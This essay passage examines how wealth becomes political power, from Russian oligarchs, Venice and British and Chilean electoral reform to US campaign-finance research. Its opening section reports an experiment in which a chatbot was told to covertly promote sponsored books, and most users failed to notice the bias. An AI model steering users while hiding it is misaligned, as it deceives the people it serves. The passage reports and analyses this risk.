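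Governments have some influence too. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order gives companies a financial reason to please the administration, much as printing contracts did for newspapers in 1870, though supporters see it as protection against bias.

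An experiment with books suggests that steering by a chatbot can be hard to notice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports what happened when 2,012 readers each chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the books had secretly been marked as sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot was told to promote them. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning to the chatbot lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the chatbot was also told to hide what it was doing, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than 15% reported noticing any bias.

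People care more about how they vote than about which novel they read, so political steering would probably work less well. The low rate of detection is more worrying. Newspapers became independent partly because a paper that suppressed a big story lost readers to one that printed it. If users can't tell that an answer is slanted, C in the newspaper model is close to zero, and a company loses almost nothing by slanting it. Advertising may not help either. It freed newspapers from political parties because advertisers bought space next to the news, but an AI company can sell influence over the answer itself.

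### One newspaper among many, or one private adviser

A newspaper prints the same page for everyone who buys it, which allowed Hearst's paper to expose Otis and allowed Gentzkow and colleagues, 130 years later, to count the papers that had ignored Ames's letter. An AI system gives each person a separate answer that no competitor sees. Newspaper buyers could see rival headlines at the newsstand, but people see a second AI system's answer only if they ask for it.

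Newspaper owners also needed reporters, editors and printers, who had some economic leverage because they could quit or take a story elsewhere. A few engineers can change an AI model's instructions for all its users within hours. The engineers could also refuse or talk to the press, but there are far fewer of them, and AI may eventually do their work.

AI systems are in one respect easier to examine than Otis was, because researchers can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times and record how its answers change. Such tests work well for detecting a slant that every user receives, but not for detecting one tailored to what the system has learned about a particular person. Salvi and colleagues note that outsiders can't properly audit a system without its instructions and records.

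Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns and companies might get better systems than their opponents, or the firms supplying the systems might decide which positions the systems will argue for. The second risk would remain even if everybody had equal access. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and local activists compete with rich opponents, and accurate systems could leave voters better informed. A market with many suppliers would make these benefits more likely, as it did for newspapers.

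### What single conversations can't show

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan and three co-authors expect mass persuasion by AI to have less effect than people fear. Most people pay little attention to political news, and AI doesn't change that. A rough calculation supports them. If one voter in ten had a conversation like those in the 2026 experiments, the 1.9-point effect that remained months later would average about 0.2 points across the electorate. One in ten may be too high, since the researchers paid participants and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

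But these experiments measure how far one conversation moves one person while everything else in society stays the same. People may consult the same assistant every day for years, about their health, work and families as well as politics, and nobody knows whether the effects would fade between conversations or build up. If users pass on what they have heard, people who never use the assistant change their minds too, and comparing users with non-users would understate the effect. A slant in an assistant that everyone uses also pushes them all in the same direction, whereas rival campaigns may cancel each other out.

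Kulveit and colleagues worry about this slower kind of influence, in which AI gradually takes over the production of culture. The Italian evidence makes their worry more plausible. A survey taken after an evening of Berlusconi's game shows would probably have found no change in political opinions, but the towns that received the shows early voted differently for years. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, goes further and argues that cultural disempowerment prevents people from recognizing it, because culture shapes the preferences they would use to judge what they had lost. That may be true for the people affected, but outsiders can still detect a change if they have a comparison group. Durante and colleagues had one because the signal reached some towns years before others. Outside researchers usually have no such group for AI, because companies tend to release a new model to most of their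 users at about the same time. The companies could create one by giving randomly chosen users different versions for several years.

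## Other countries: how fast wealth became power and what reversed it

The United States may be unusual in having ended its Gilded Age without a revolution or a dictator. Russian businessmen gained national influence within a few years, and then a president crushed the most independent of them. Venetian merchants spent centuries opening their city's government before the richest families closed it again.

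### Russia's bankers and the election of 1996

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Russian government began selling or giving away much of what it owned. By 1995 it badly needed money, but parliament had forbidden it to sell shares in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin, who had founded his main bank only two years earlier, suggested a way around the ban. Businessmen would lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. If the government hadn't repaid them by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit.

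Under this scheme, known as loans for shares, investors lent about $800 million against stakes in 12 companies, according to *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010). The people running the auctions often won them. The auction for 40% of the oil company Surgutneftegaz took place in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's pension fund won. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders mostly sold the shares to themselves. Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank got 45% of the oil company Yukos for about $159 million.

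The lenders had a strong reason to help President Boris Yeltsin. They had lent the money before the election of June 1996 but could take ownership only after it, and many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win and cancel the deals. Leading businessmen backed Yeltsin with money and television coverage, and he won the run-off in July by 54% to 40%. Potanin joined the government as a deputy prime minister the next month.

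Treisman doubts the scheme was needed to win the businessmen's support, since they already feared a return to communism. Vladimir Gusinsky used his television network, NTV, to support Yeltsin even though he got no shares. But Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme. Either way, the government and the businessmen influenced each other, because the government was buying political help from the people it sold property to.

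Treisman also argues critics exaggerate how cheaply the bankers got their shares. At October 1995 market prices, Khodorkovsky, Potanin and Boris Berezovsky together underpaid by about $185 million for their stakes in three large companies. The Soviet-era managers of two oil companies got a $542 million discount on shares in their own firms. Only one of the three bankers got a larger discount than the average of about 34% at which governments in other emerging markets sold shares. But market prices are a poor guide when organisers exclude rival buyers. Treisman himself describes disqualified bidders tearing open envelopes that contained offers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars above the winning bid. Some may not have had the money, but their offers suggest the state could have got much more.

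### Laws made for particular companies

Companies also won favours from regional governments, though this attracted less attention. *Laws for Sale* (Slinko, Zhuravskaya and Yakovlev, 2005) measured each firm's political power by the preferential treatment it received in regional laws and regulations from 1992 to 2000. Politically powerful firms performed better on average. In regions where firms had captured more of the government, powerful firms did better still, while other firms did worse and small businesses suffered.

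Successful firms may find it easier to win favours, so the first result doesn't prove that favours made them successful. The losses of unconnected firms are harder to explain that way, although badly governed regions may have been worse places to do business for other reasons.

Some of the money flowed back to politicians. Mironov and Zhuravskaya (2013), in *Corruption in Procurement and Shadow Campaign Financing*, found that large firms with government contracts secretly financed regional election campaigns. They rejected the theory that such payments are harmless because they only help efficient firms get around bad rules.

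*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) reported that by 2003, 22 business groups controlled about 39% of sales in a World Bank sample of large Russian firms. Russians call the men who ran these groups oligarchs, meaning businessmen with enough resources to influence national politics. Most of them had not made their fortunes through the loans-for-shares scheme.

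### How a president subdued the oligarchs

Television gave the oligarchs an independent source of political power. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya (2011) compared places that could and couldn't receive Gusinsky's NTV before the 1999 parliamentary election, when the network opposed the government's party. They estimated that access to NTV cut that party's vote share by 8.9 percentage points.

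Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and moved against the television owners first. Police briefly jailed Gusinsky that June, and the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over NTV the next year. Berezovsky, who had influence over another national channel, went into exile. The remaining oligarchs believed they could keep their companies if they stayed out of politics.

The political scientist William Tompson (2004) admits that he was among those who mistook Putin's bargain for a lasting settlement. Putin had no way to guarantee his side of it, and his promises became less credible as he consolidated power, because a stronger president has less to fear from breaking them.

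Khodorkovsky, by then the richest man in Russia, gave money to opposition parties. The authorities arrested him in October 2003, and a court sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2005. The state then took over most of Yukos, his oil company. Russia Matters' *Khodorkovsky Marks the Spot* treats the case as the turning point from economic freedom to state control. His donations may not have been the original reason for the arrest, since Vadim Volkov notes that Putin had asked prosecutors to look into one of the Khodorkovsky group's privatisation deals as early as December 2002. Whatever the motive, the arrest warned other oligarchs.

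The businessmen's independent power had lasted between five and eight years. Khodorkovsky had more money than any other Russian but couldn't protect himself, because owners depend on courts and police to enforce their property rights, and Putin controlled both. This is evidence against the idea that wealth and power simply reinforce each other.

However, the public did not gain the power that the oligarchs lost. The Kremlin took control of national television, and in 2004 Putin abolished elections for regional governors. The oligarchs could no longer challenge the president, but cooperative businessmen still lobbied successfully for favours at consumers' expense. Guriev and Rachinsky describe how the car industry, much of which belonged to the aluminium magnate Oleg Deripaska, obtained import barriers worth $2,000 to $4,000 a car when Russian cars sold for $4,000 to $8,000. These barriers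 helped keep Russia out of the World Trade Organization, although the president had made joining a priority.

### Venice opens and closes

Wealth became power much more slowly in Venice. From the tenth century, trade with Constantinople and the eastern Mediterranean made many merchants rich, and they used their wealth to restrain the doge, the city's ruler. After 1032 doges could no longer choose their successors. In 1172, after a mob killed a doge whose naval expedition had failed, the leading merchants created the Great Council, an elected parliament with a limited franchise.

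Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change*, link the wide spread of wealth to a contract called the *colleganza*. An investor who stayed at home funded a voyage and usually took 75% of the profit. The travelling merchant took the other 25%, so he could become rich without any capital of his own.

This mobility threatened the old families. Puga and Trefler traced 8,178 entries in the council's membership lists from 1261 to 1296. By the 1290s, families that had held no seats in the 1260s held 13% of the seats, while 47 of the original 162 families had lost all of theirs. After four failed attempts, the old families won a vote on February 28, 1297 that let recent members keep their seats with the support of 12 of the 40 members of a smaller council, which the old families controlled. Newcomers faced much harder conditions. By 1323 a man could sit in the Great Council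 only if his father and grandfather had done so.

The leading families protected this closure by sharing its benefits. They gave hereditary seats to 107 families that had held none just before 1297 and might otherwise have led a revolt. The council more than doubled, from about 415 members to about 950, so someone judging Venice by the size of its parliament would have thought it was becoming more democratic. They also used force. After an armed uprising in 1310, they created the Council of Ten, a secretive body that soon had its own police.

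Political control then brought more wealth. From the 1320s only nobles could bid to operate the state's galleys, which carried the most valuable goods, and a 1324 law barred merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving *colleganza* contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342.

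Different notaries may have served different customers, so Puga and Trefler also checked the contracts of a single notary who worked both before and after the law. Commoners' share of his contracts fell from 7 of 44 to 1 of 34, a drop that would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The contracts alone are only suggestive, but the rules for the galley auctions explicitly excluded commoners. By the early sixteenth century, 30 men from 17 families owned 38% of all galley shares.

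The nobles' monopoly on political office lasted until Napoleon conquered Venice in 1797. The merchants of 1172 had limited the doge's power but hadn't prevented a council majority from making its own position permanent. Like the American bankers of 1896, the old families acted when they felt threatened.

### Britain limits campaign spending

British parliamentary candidates in the nineteenth century usually paid for their own campaigns, and many also paid for votes and drink. An 1854 law required them to publish accounts, which were often false. Even after Parliament introduced the secret ballot in 1872, bribery was widespread at the 1880 general election.

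Britain's Corrupt and Illegal Practices Prevention Act of 1883 limited each candidate's spending according to the number of voters in the constituency. Nearly all payments had to go through a single agent, and judges could cancel the election of a candidate who broke the rules. Defeated rivals could bring a case themselves and had a strong motive to do so. The American ban on corporate donations lacked such motivated enforcers for decades. Members of Parliament also had a reason to vote for limits, since they were paying for expensive campaigns themselves.

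Candidates' declared spending fell from about £1.7 million in 1880 to about £1.0 million in 1885, while the number of registered voters nearly doubled, so spending per voter fell by about two-thirds. The Act wasn't the only cause, because Parliament also redrew the constituencies before the 1885 election and abolished many small ones where bribery had been easy. The limits didn't apply to the national parties until 2000. Party leaders raised money centrally, partly by arranging peerages and knighthoods for donors, a trade that Parliament made illegal in 1925.

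Later changes to the limits are a better test of how they affect competition. Alexander Fouirnaies (2021) collected the spending of more than 70,000 British candidates from 1885 to 2019 and used reforms that changed the limits in some constituencies but not others. When the limits rose, campaigns cost more, fewer candidates stood, elections became less competitive and incumbents gained a larger advantage. Labour candidates were at a particular disadvantage. These results contradict the common objection that spending limits protect incumbents by stopping challengers from becoming known.

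Eric Avis and three co-authors (2022) found similar effects in Brazil, where stricter spending limits in mayoral races attracted more candidates, made the candidate pool less wealthy, and made incumbents less likely to be reelected. Education and health policy didn't measurably improve in the short run, so more open elections may not change policy quickly.

Acemoglu and Robinson's contest model helps explain why a spending limit could matter so much. In the earlier example, ten landowners win 75% of the time with or without democracy, because they spend more under democracy. If a law capped that spending at what they would have spent without democracy, and the vote were worth one unit of power, their chance of winning would fall to 32%. This assumes that they can't find another channel for their money, which British party leaders evidently could.

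### Chile's secret ballot

Chilean landowners controlled their workers' livelihoods, so they didn't need to pay for each vote. Many workers lived on the estate, received a house and a plot of land as part of their pay, and had a lot to lose if the landowner dismissed them. Until 1958 parties printed their own ballots, and a landowner could give his workers ballots for the party he favored and take the workers to the polls. That year the government introduced a single official ballot, which made votes secret in practice.

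Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008) compared areas where such workers were common with areas where they were rare. Before the reform, areas with more of these workers supported the right-wing parties associated with landowners much more strongly. After it, the difference disappeared. This evidence is unusually clear because a general change in political opinion would have affected both kinds of area.

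Baland and Robinson (2012) estimated that the reform reduced land prices by about 26% in areas where landowners had controlled their workers' votes. Buyers had apparently been paying for political influence as well as land. Some of the fall may instead have come from fear that a government free of landowners' influence would take their land.

If so, the buyers were right to worry. The two traditional right-wing parties won about 30% of the vote in the congressional elections of 1961 and less than 13% in 1965, partly because conservative voters switched to the Christian Democrats to keep the left out. A law of 1967 allowed the government to break up large estates. In 1973 the army overthrew the socialist president Salvador Allende, and the military government returned some of the land to its former owners. The coup had many causes besides land, including an economic collapse, but it fits Acemoglu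 and Robinson's model, in which a reform that makes it harder for an elite to win elections can give it a stronger reason to abolish them.

### England's landed class

Kulveit and colleagues took their example of England's declining aristocrats from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), he rejects the idea that people who own capital before advanced AI arrives will stay in charge afterwards. The aristocrats lost out to entrepreneurs because the entrepreneurs' new industries grew much faster than farm rents.

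The aristocrats did lose, but it took a very long time. The first modern factories opened in the 1770s and 1780s, but Manchester and other industrial towns got their own members of Parliament only in 1832. According to the historian David Cannadine, landowners made up most of the House of Commons until the 1880s and most of the cabinet until about 1905. The House of Lords kept its power to block legislation until 1911. William Rubinstein, who studied the estates of rich Britons, found that more than half of the very richest were landowners until about 1880, helped by the coal and the growing cities on their land.

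English history therefore supports Millidge's view of the outcome but suggests that a class can hold office for a century after it stops leading the economy. His best reply is that the AI transition would be much faster. The British economy grew by about 2% a year between 1780 and 1880, so it doubled roughly three times before landowners lost their majority in the Commons. An economy growing by 20% a year would double three times in about 11 years.

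Political change may not speed up to match, though. Landowners lost power partly through successive extensions of the vote, each of which took years of organising, protest and argument. Faster growth doesn't shorten a parliamentary term or make people form movements faster. In a rapid transition, the old owners might keep their offices long after they stopped understanding or controlling the economy, or the new owners might take over before anyone else had organised.

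Millidge's analogy is more convincing as a warning to today's owners than as a guide to what would happen to everyone else, because the entrepreneurs still needed human workers.

### Four crises that ended mildly

Landowners in Parliament voted for some of the laws that weakened them. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of cooperation from elites explains why some societies escape disaster. The paper looks for three pressures that tend to precede a crisis: falling living standards, too many ambitious people competing for too few elite positions, and a government short of money. It examines four crises that ended fairly mildly, chosen from an earlier sample of 168.

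In 494 BC, ordinary Romans protested by leaving the city and occupying a nearby hill. Over the next two centuries, the aristocrats cancelled debts, distributed land and gave commoners political representation. In Britain, Parliament extended the vote and passed laws to improve conditions for workers. In Russia, Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs against the wishes of many nobles. In the United States, Progressive and New Deal laws strengthened workers' rights, with support from some leading industrialists.

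Hoyer and colleagues offer a hopeful reading, in which reforms eased the crises because enough powerful people saw the danger early and gave up some of their advantages, and a pessimistic one, in which these countries were lucky. All four had recently gained territory, which supplied extra resources, and Rome and Britain could send discontented citizens elsewhere. Frequent wars also gave rulers a reason to keep the population loyal and healthy. Roman aristocrats made concessions to people they needed as soldiers and farmers, and being needed in this way is a form of economic leverage.

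The successes look less impressive given their dates. Hoyer and colleagues write that Britain extended the vote to all male citizens in 1867, but that year's law mainly benefited working men in towns. All men got the vote only in 1918, 80 years after the Chartists demanded it in the People's Charter. Rome's reforms took 207 years. In Russia, revolutionaries assassinated Tsar Alexander II in 1881 and the monarchy fell in 1917, so Hoyer and colleagues concede that his reforms arguably only delayed the crisis.

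A more basic problem is that Hoyer and colleagues chose the four cases because they ended mildly. To learn whether concessions prevent disaster, we also need to know how often elites made concessions and disaster followed anyway. If elites made serious concessions in 60% of all crises and these had no effect, there would still be about a 13% chance that all four mild cases included them. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that elites in the violent cases mostly resisted reform, but they don't examine those cases in the paper. They acknowledge that firm conclusions would require a larger, systematic sample.

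The choice of countries has the same bias as the choice of Gilded Age scandals. Historians study the Progressive Era because it produced reforms, and they study Russia's oligarchs because their rise was dramatic. Countries where rich people tried to gain power and quietly failed, or where they gained it and nobody resisted, get much less attention. The Chilean and British studies of voting are less vulnerable to this bias because each compares places within one country under different rules.

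### Comparing the lags

| Case | What changed | Lag | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's bankers | They got stakes in state companies in 1995 and a place in the government in 1996 | 2 to 7 years from the founding of their banks | 5 to 8 years | Putin exiled or jailed the most independent owners |
| Venice's merchants | They created a parliament in 1172 | 90 years from the trade privileges that Constantinople granted in 1082 | 125 years | The richest families began to close it |
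| Venice's richest families | They made seats hereditary between 1297 and 1323 | 125 to 151 years from the creation of the parliament | Until 1797 | Napoleon conquered the city |
| Britain's industrialists | Industrial towns got seats in Parliament in 1832 | About 50 years from the first factories | Permanent | Not reversed |
| Britain's spending limits | Parliament capped candidates' spending in 1883 | 29 years from the first law on candidates' accounts | Still in force | Not reversed |
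| Chile's secret ballot | Landowners lost control of their workers' votes in 1958 | Not known | 15 years | A military coup ended elections |

Wealth took anywhere from two years to more than a century to become political power, and the size of the fortunes doesn't explain the difference. Relative to the size of his country's economy, Potanin was far poorer in 1995 than the leading British industrialists were by the time their towns got seats in Parliament. Russia's bankers gained power quickly because the state was giving away enormous assets under new and weak rules, and a handful of officials could approve a deal. The Union Pacific's promoters had a similar opportunity when Congress handed out land and loans in the 1860s. In Venice and Britain, people with new money had to win over or replace an established political class.

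Britain waited 29 years for a working limit on spending, similar to the 20 to 33 years Americans waited for railroad regulation, antitrust enforcement and an income tax. Putin broke the oligarchs' independence in only about three years, but he did it by gathering power that nobody could later take from him.

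## What money buys in modern politics: experiments and statistical tests

Most of the historical cases are famous because money seemed to buy power. Modern American records are less selective, since they cover nearly every large donation and every vote in Congress, including the many cases in which money had no apparent effect. Political scientists who have studied these records often doubt that money has much influence, and their case is stronger than most people realise.

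### Why donors spend so little

In 1972 the economist Gordon Tullock pointed out that American campaigns cost only about $200 million, while the government's decisions were worth hundreds of billions. If donations bought policy, they would have returned far more than other investments, and companies should have kept giving more until the returns fell.

*Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) showed that the puzzle remained thirty years later. In the 2000 elections, candidates, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Defence contractors and their employees gave $13.2 million, while the government bought $134 billion of military goods and services. Legal limits can't explain why companies gave so little. A company's political action committee (PAC), which collects donations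 from its managers, could give a candidate $10,000 in each two-year cycle, but only 4% of PAC contributions came near that limit. Of the 500 largest companies, 40% had no PAC.

Ansolabehere and his co-authors conclude that most donors give because they care about an election or because a friend asked, much as they might give to public radio, rather than as an investment. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, far too little to buy a favour. Rich executives gave a similar share of their income to everyone else: the top managers of 12 large corporations gave about 0.05% of their pay, while campaigns overall received 0.04% of national income. Candidates in close races raised most of their extra money from small donors, so they had little need to sell policy to large ones.

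Studies of votes in Congress give similar results. In nearly 40 earlier studies, about three-quarters of the tests found that contributions had no significant effect on how members voted, or an effect in the wrong direction. Ansolabehere and colleagues also analysed the scores from 0 to 100 that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members between 1978 and 1994. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most two points higher, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican added more than 30 points. When they followed the same members over time, the effect of contributions disappeared.

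This is good evidence about why most people donate, but a donation can influence a politician whatever the donor's motive. Ansolabehere and his co-authors accept that candidates may adjust their policies to suit people who can afford to give, as if those people had extra votes. Studies of legislators' votes are also hard to interpret because donors choose whom to support. The studies overstate money's influence if donors give mainly to politicians who already agree with them, and understate it if donors give mainly to those who are undecided. A recorded vote is also the last and most public step in making a law, so these studies miss the private persuasion that worried the Crédit Mobilier committee.

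The US sugar subsidy is hard for the sceptics to explain. The political economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that without the industry's donations, the House would have voted 210 to 203 to end the subsidy in 1985. Instead, the House kept it by 267 to 146. On his estimate, $192,000 in contributions saved a benefit that government auditors later valued at $1.1 billion a year. The subsidy cost each American only a little over $4 a year, so hardly anyone had a reason to oppose it.

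### Donors and access

In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get special treatment by varying what congressional offices knew about people asking for a meeting. In the summer of 2013, a liberal group called CREDO Action emailed the offices of 191 House members from one party to request meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In every district, the people who wanted to attend had donated to political campaigns. The experimenters sorted the offices into groups of three similar members. One randomly chosen office in each group received an email that called the visitors donors, while the other two received the same email with the word "constituents" instead.

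| Who met the visitors | Offices told they were constituents | Offices told they were donors |
|---|---|---|
| The member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or the chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The last row's difference could easily be chance, so being a donor mainly got people a meeting with someone more senior. The percentages come from small numbers. Eight of the 64 offices in the donor group offered a meeting with the member or chief of staff, compared with three of the other 127. Even so, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

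The emails didn't mention any gift to the member, and the visitors were ordinary people. A summary of the experiment on the Scholars Strategy Network website implies that someone who gives a fortune to a super PAC would get a hearing more readily, which is a reasonable guess. The experiment can't show whether the meetings changed policy, because only nine members later co-sponsored the bill, the same share in both groups.

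In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez tried something similar with public records requests to local governments in five states, and found no evidence that donors did better. The two results are compatible, because officials who answer records requests are legally required to do so and usually don't need campaign money, whereas a congressman decides for himself how to spend his time.

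### What campaign spending does to votes

The candidate who spends more wins up to 90% of the time, according to *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash* (Lake, 2026). But strategists from both parties told Lake that money goes to likely winners more than it causes candidates to win. Donors like to back someone who is going to be in office, so the figure is very weak evidence of what the money achieved.

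Experiments give a much lower estimate. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising with nine new ones. Its best estimate is that such contact has zero effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Contact was more persuasive in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

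Television advertising has a small effect that only very large samples can detect. Neighbouring counties in the same state sometimes belong to different television markets, so their residents see different numbers of ads for the same candidates. In elections from 2000 to 2018, a presidential candidate who showed 100 more ads than the opponent in the last two months gained about 0.02 percentage points of the vote. The same advantage gained a candidate about 0.04 points in a Senate race, 0.08 in a House race and 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. An extra vote cost roughly $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. At $200 a vote, a Senate candidate who outspent an opponent by $2 million would gain about 10,000 votes, enough to decide a few very close elections.

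Advertising works better lower down the ballot mainly because voters know less about the candidates. In surveys, 47% of people couldn't say how liberal or conservative their House candidates were, compared with 15% for presidential candidates.

*The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* (Cameron, 2026) describes several expensive defeats for billionaires in the 2026 midterms, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Elon Musk spent about $445 million, much of it to help the Republican Ken Paxton in the Texas Senate race, and Paxton lost. The financier Jeff Yass and his wife were the main backers of Vivek Ramaswamy, who lost the race for governor of Ohio by seven points. The money may still have had an effect, since the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and Republicans might have lost more without it. Total outside spending was also more evenly split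 than billionaires' money. Nearly 80% of billionaires' money favoured Republicans by July, but outside groups ended up spending $1.91 billion on the Republican side and $1.71 billion on the Democratic side, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026).

### Returns to lobbying

Interest groups seem to think that lobbying is a more useful way to spend money than elections. In 1997 and 1998 they spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what their PACs gave to candidates.

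A 2004 tax law let multinational companies bring home foreign profits at a rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) calculated that the companies that had lobbied for it saved $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. This estimate is a poor guide to lobbying in general, because it covers only a campaign that succeeded and attributes the entire gain to lobbying, as if Congress would never have passed the law otherwise. Hundreds of companies that hadn't joined the campaign also used the tax break, so each of them had a good reason to let others pay for the lobbying.

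Karam Kang (2016) avoided the first of these problems by studying hundreds of energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008, including those that failed. She found that lobbying had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but that the average return was more than 130%. A small effect can bring a large return when a policy is worth enough money. Suppose a $2 million campaign raises the chance of a $500 million subsidy by one percentage point. The campaign would almost never change the outcome, but its expected benefit would be $5 million, a return of 150%.

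Kang's result resolves much of Tullock's puzzle. The first lobbyist gets a company a hearing and the tenth adds little, so the return on the next dollar can be ordinary even when the average return is high. This gives companies little reason to spend more. Free-riding also holds spending down, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's contest model, where an elite that spends very little can still usually win.

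The return on lobbying depends heavily on whom the lobbyist can reach. John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman (2006) studied universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are grants that Congress writes into the budget for a named recipient. A university whose representative sat on the House committee that controls spending received $20 to $36 for each dollar of lobbying. Universities represented on neither that committee nor its Senate counterpart gained nothing measurable from lobbying. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so their clients had evidently been paying for the connection.

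The best evidence against the power of lobbying comes from Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors (2009), who followed 98 issues chosen to represent what lobbyists worked on. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other. On more than half of the issues nothing had changed after four years, because defending an existing policy is much easier than changing it. But if existing policy already favours the rich, for example because their predecessors won earlier contests, they can keep their gains without winning anything new.

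### Visible and quiet politics

Money therefore seems to have weak effects on well-known candidates in general elections and stronger effects on obscure candidates, subsidies and tax rules. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) calls the second kind of contest "quiet politics". When voters pay little attention to an issue, politicians rely on what lobbyists tell them and risk nothing by agreeing. Business often loses once voters start to care, as patent medicine makers did in 1906 after journalists told people what was in the bottles.

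Blocking a law quietly is especially easy. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill to protect children on social media, but House leaders never held a vote on it. Krugman blames the financial clout of Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta. The House leaders said they were worried about free speech, and nobody can show which reason mattered more. A study of recorded votes would miss this episode because the House never voted.

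### Does policy follow the rich?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) tried to measure influence by its results, however it was exerted. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in federal policy from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the opinions of middle-income people, the opinions of affluent people, and the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

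Gilens and Page found that the US government adopted a policy change about 18% of the time when only a fifth of affluent people supported it, and about 45% of the time when four-fifths did. Interest groups mattered too. Once Gilens and Page accounted for both, what middle-income people wanted made almost no difference. Newspapers reported the finding as showing that the United States was an oligarchy.

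Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually agree. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, affluent people got their way 53% of the time and middle-income people 47%, a difference that could easily be chance. Omar Bashir (2015) used simulated data to show that Gilens and Page's statistical method can badly underestimate the influence of the middle class when the two groups' opinions are so similar.

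But many of those 185 disagreements were tiny. If 51% of one group supports a policy and 49% of the other does, we learn little from the outcome about who has power. In earlier work, Gilens found that when the groups' support differed by more than ten points, policy followed affluent opinion and showed no relationship with middle-income opinion. He uses the phrase "democracy by coincidence" because people in the middle get what they want mostly when richer people want it too.

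The critics are right that the study doesn't show an oligarchy imposing unpopular laws, but Gilens is also right that people can get the policies they want without having influence, and that matters more for the fear of disempowerment. An affluent engineer and a middle-income nurse agree about a lot because both live on wages and use the same roads, hospitals and schools. If the rich came to live entirely on the profits of AI, their interests could move away from everyone else's, and middle-income people could no longer count on getting what they want just because the rich want it too.

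Evidence from other countries suggests that policy follows the opinions of the rich somewhat more closely than those of other people. Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard reviewed more than a thousand estimates from 25 studies and generally found this gap, but its size depended heavily on the statistical model. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, compared many countries and reached the conclusion in its title. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found a gap even in Germany, where parties get much of their income from the state and private donations matter far less than in the United States. Some of the American gap therefore probably has causes other than donations, such as politicians being well-off themselves.

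None of this research measures the power of billionaires. The "affluent" people in Gilens and Page's data were at the 90th percentile of income, about $146,000 a year for a household in 2012. Ordinary surveys include almost no very rich people. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright (2013) interviewed 83 wealthy people around Chicago and found them much more conservative than the public on taxes, regulation and welfare, so on those subjects at least, a well-paid professional's views are a poor substitute for a billionaire's.

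### Billionaires' share of the money

The 100 richest Americans paid for about 0.25% of the cost of federal elections in 2000 and about 7.5% in 2024, according to a *Washington Post* analysis in the Star Tribune's *How billionaires took over American politics*. The *New York Times* counted all billionaires who gave, and found that 300 billionaires and their close relatives supplied 19% of all contributions in 2024, compared with 0.3% in 2008 (quoted in Political Wire's *Billionaires are swaying elections everywhere*, 2026). They gave an average of $10 million each, as much as 100,000 typical donors, Common Dreams reported. The charity Oxfam attributes one dollar in six to 100 billionaire families (Fortune, 2026). Its share is higher than the *Post*'s, presumably because the biggest donors aren't always the richest people.

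Billionaires gave more in 2026 than in earlier midterms. *Billionaires Buying Elections* (Welch 2026), a count by a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, found that 170 billionaire families had spent over $1.7 billion by the end of August, compared with about $1 billion in the whole 2022 cycle. By the election, 20 individuals had put more than $2 billion into federal races. Candidates for Congress raised $3.33 billion and outside groups spent $3.69 billion, so the 20 gave the equivalent of more than a quarter of the total, although these figures don't cover exactly the same money.

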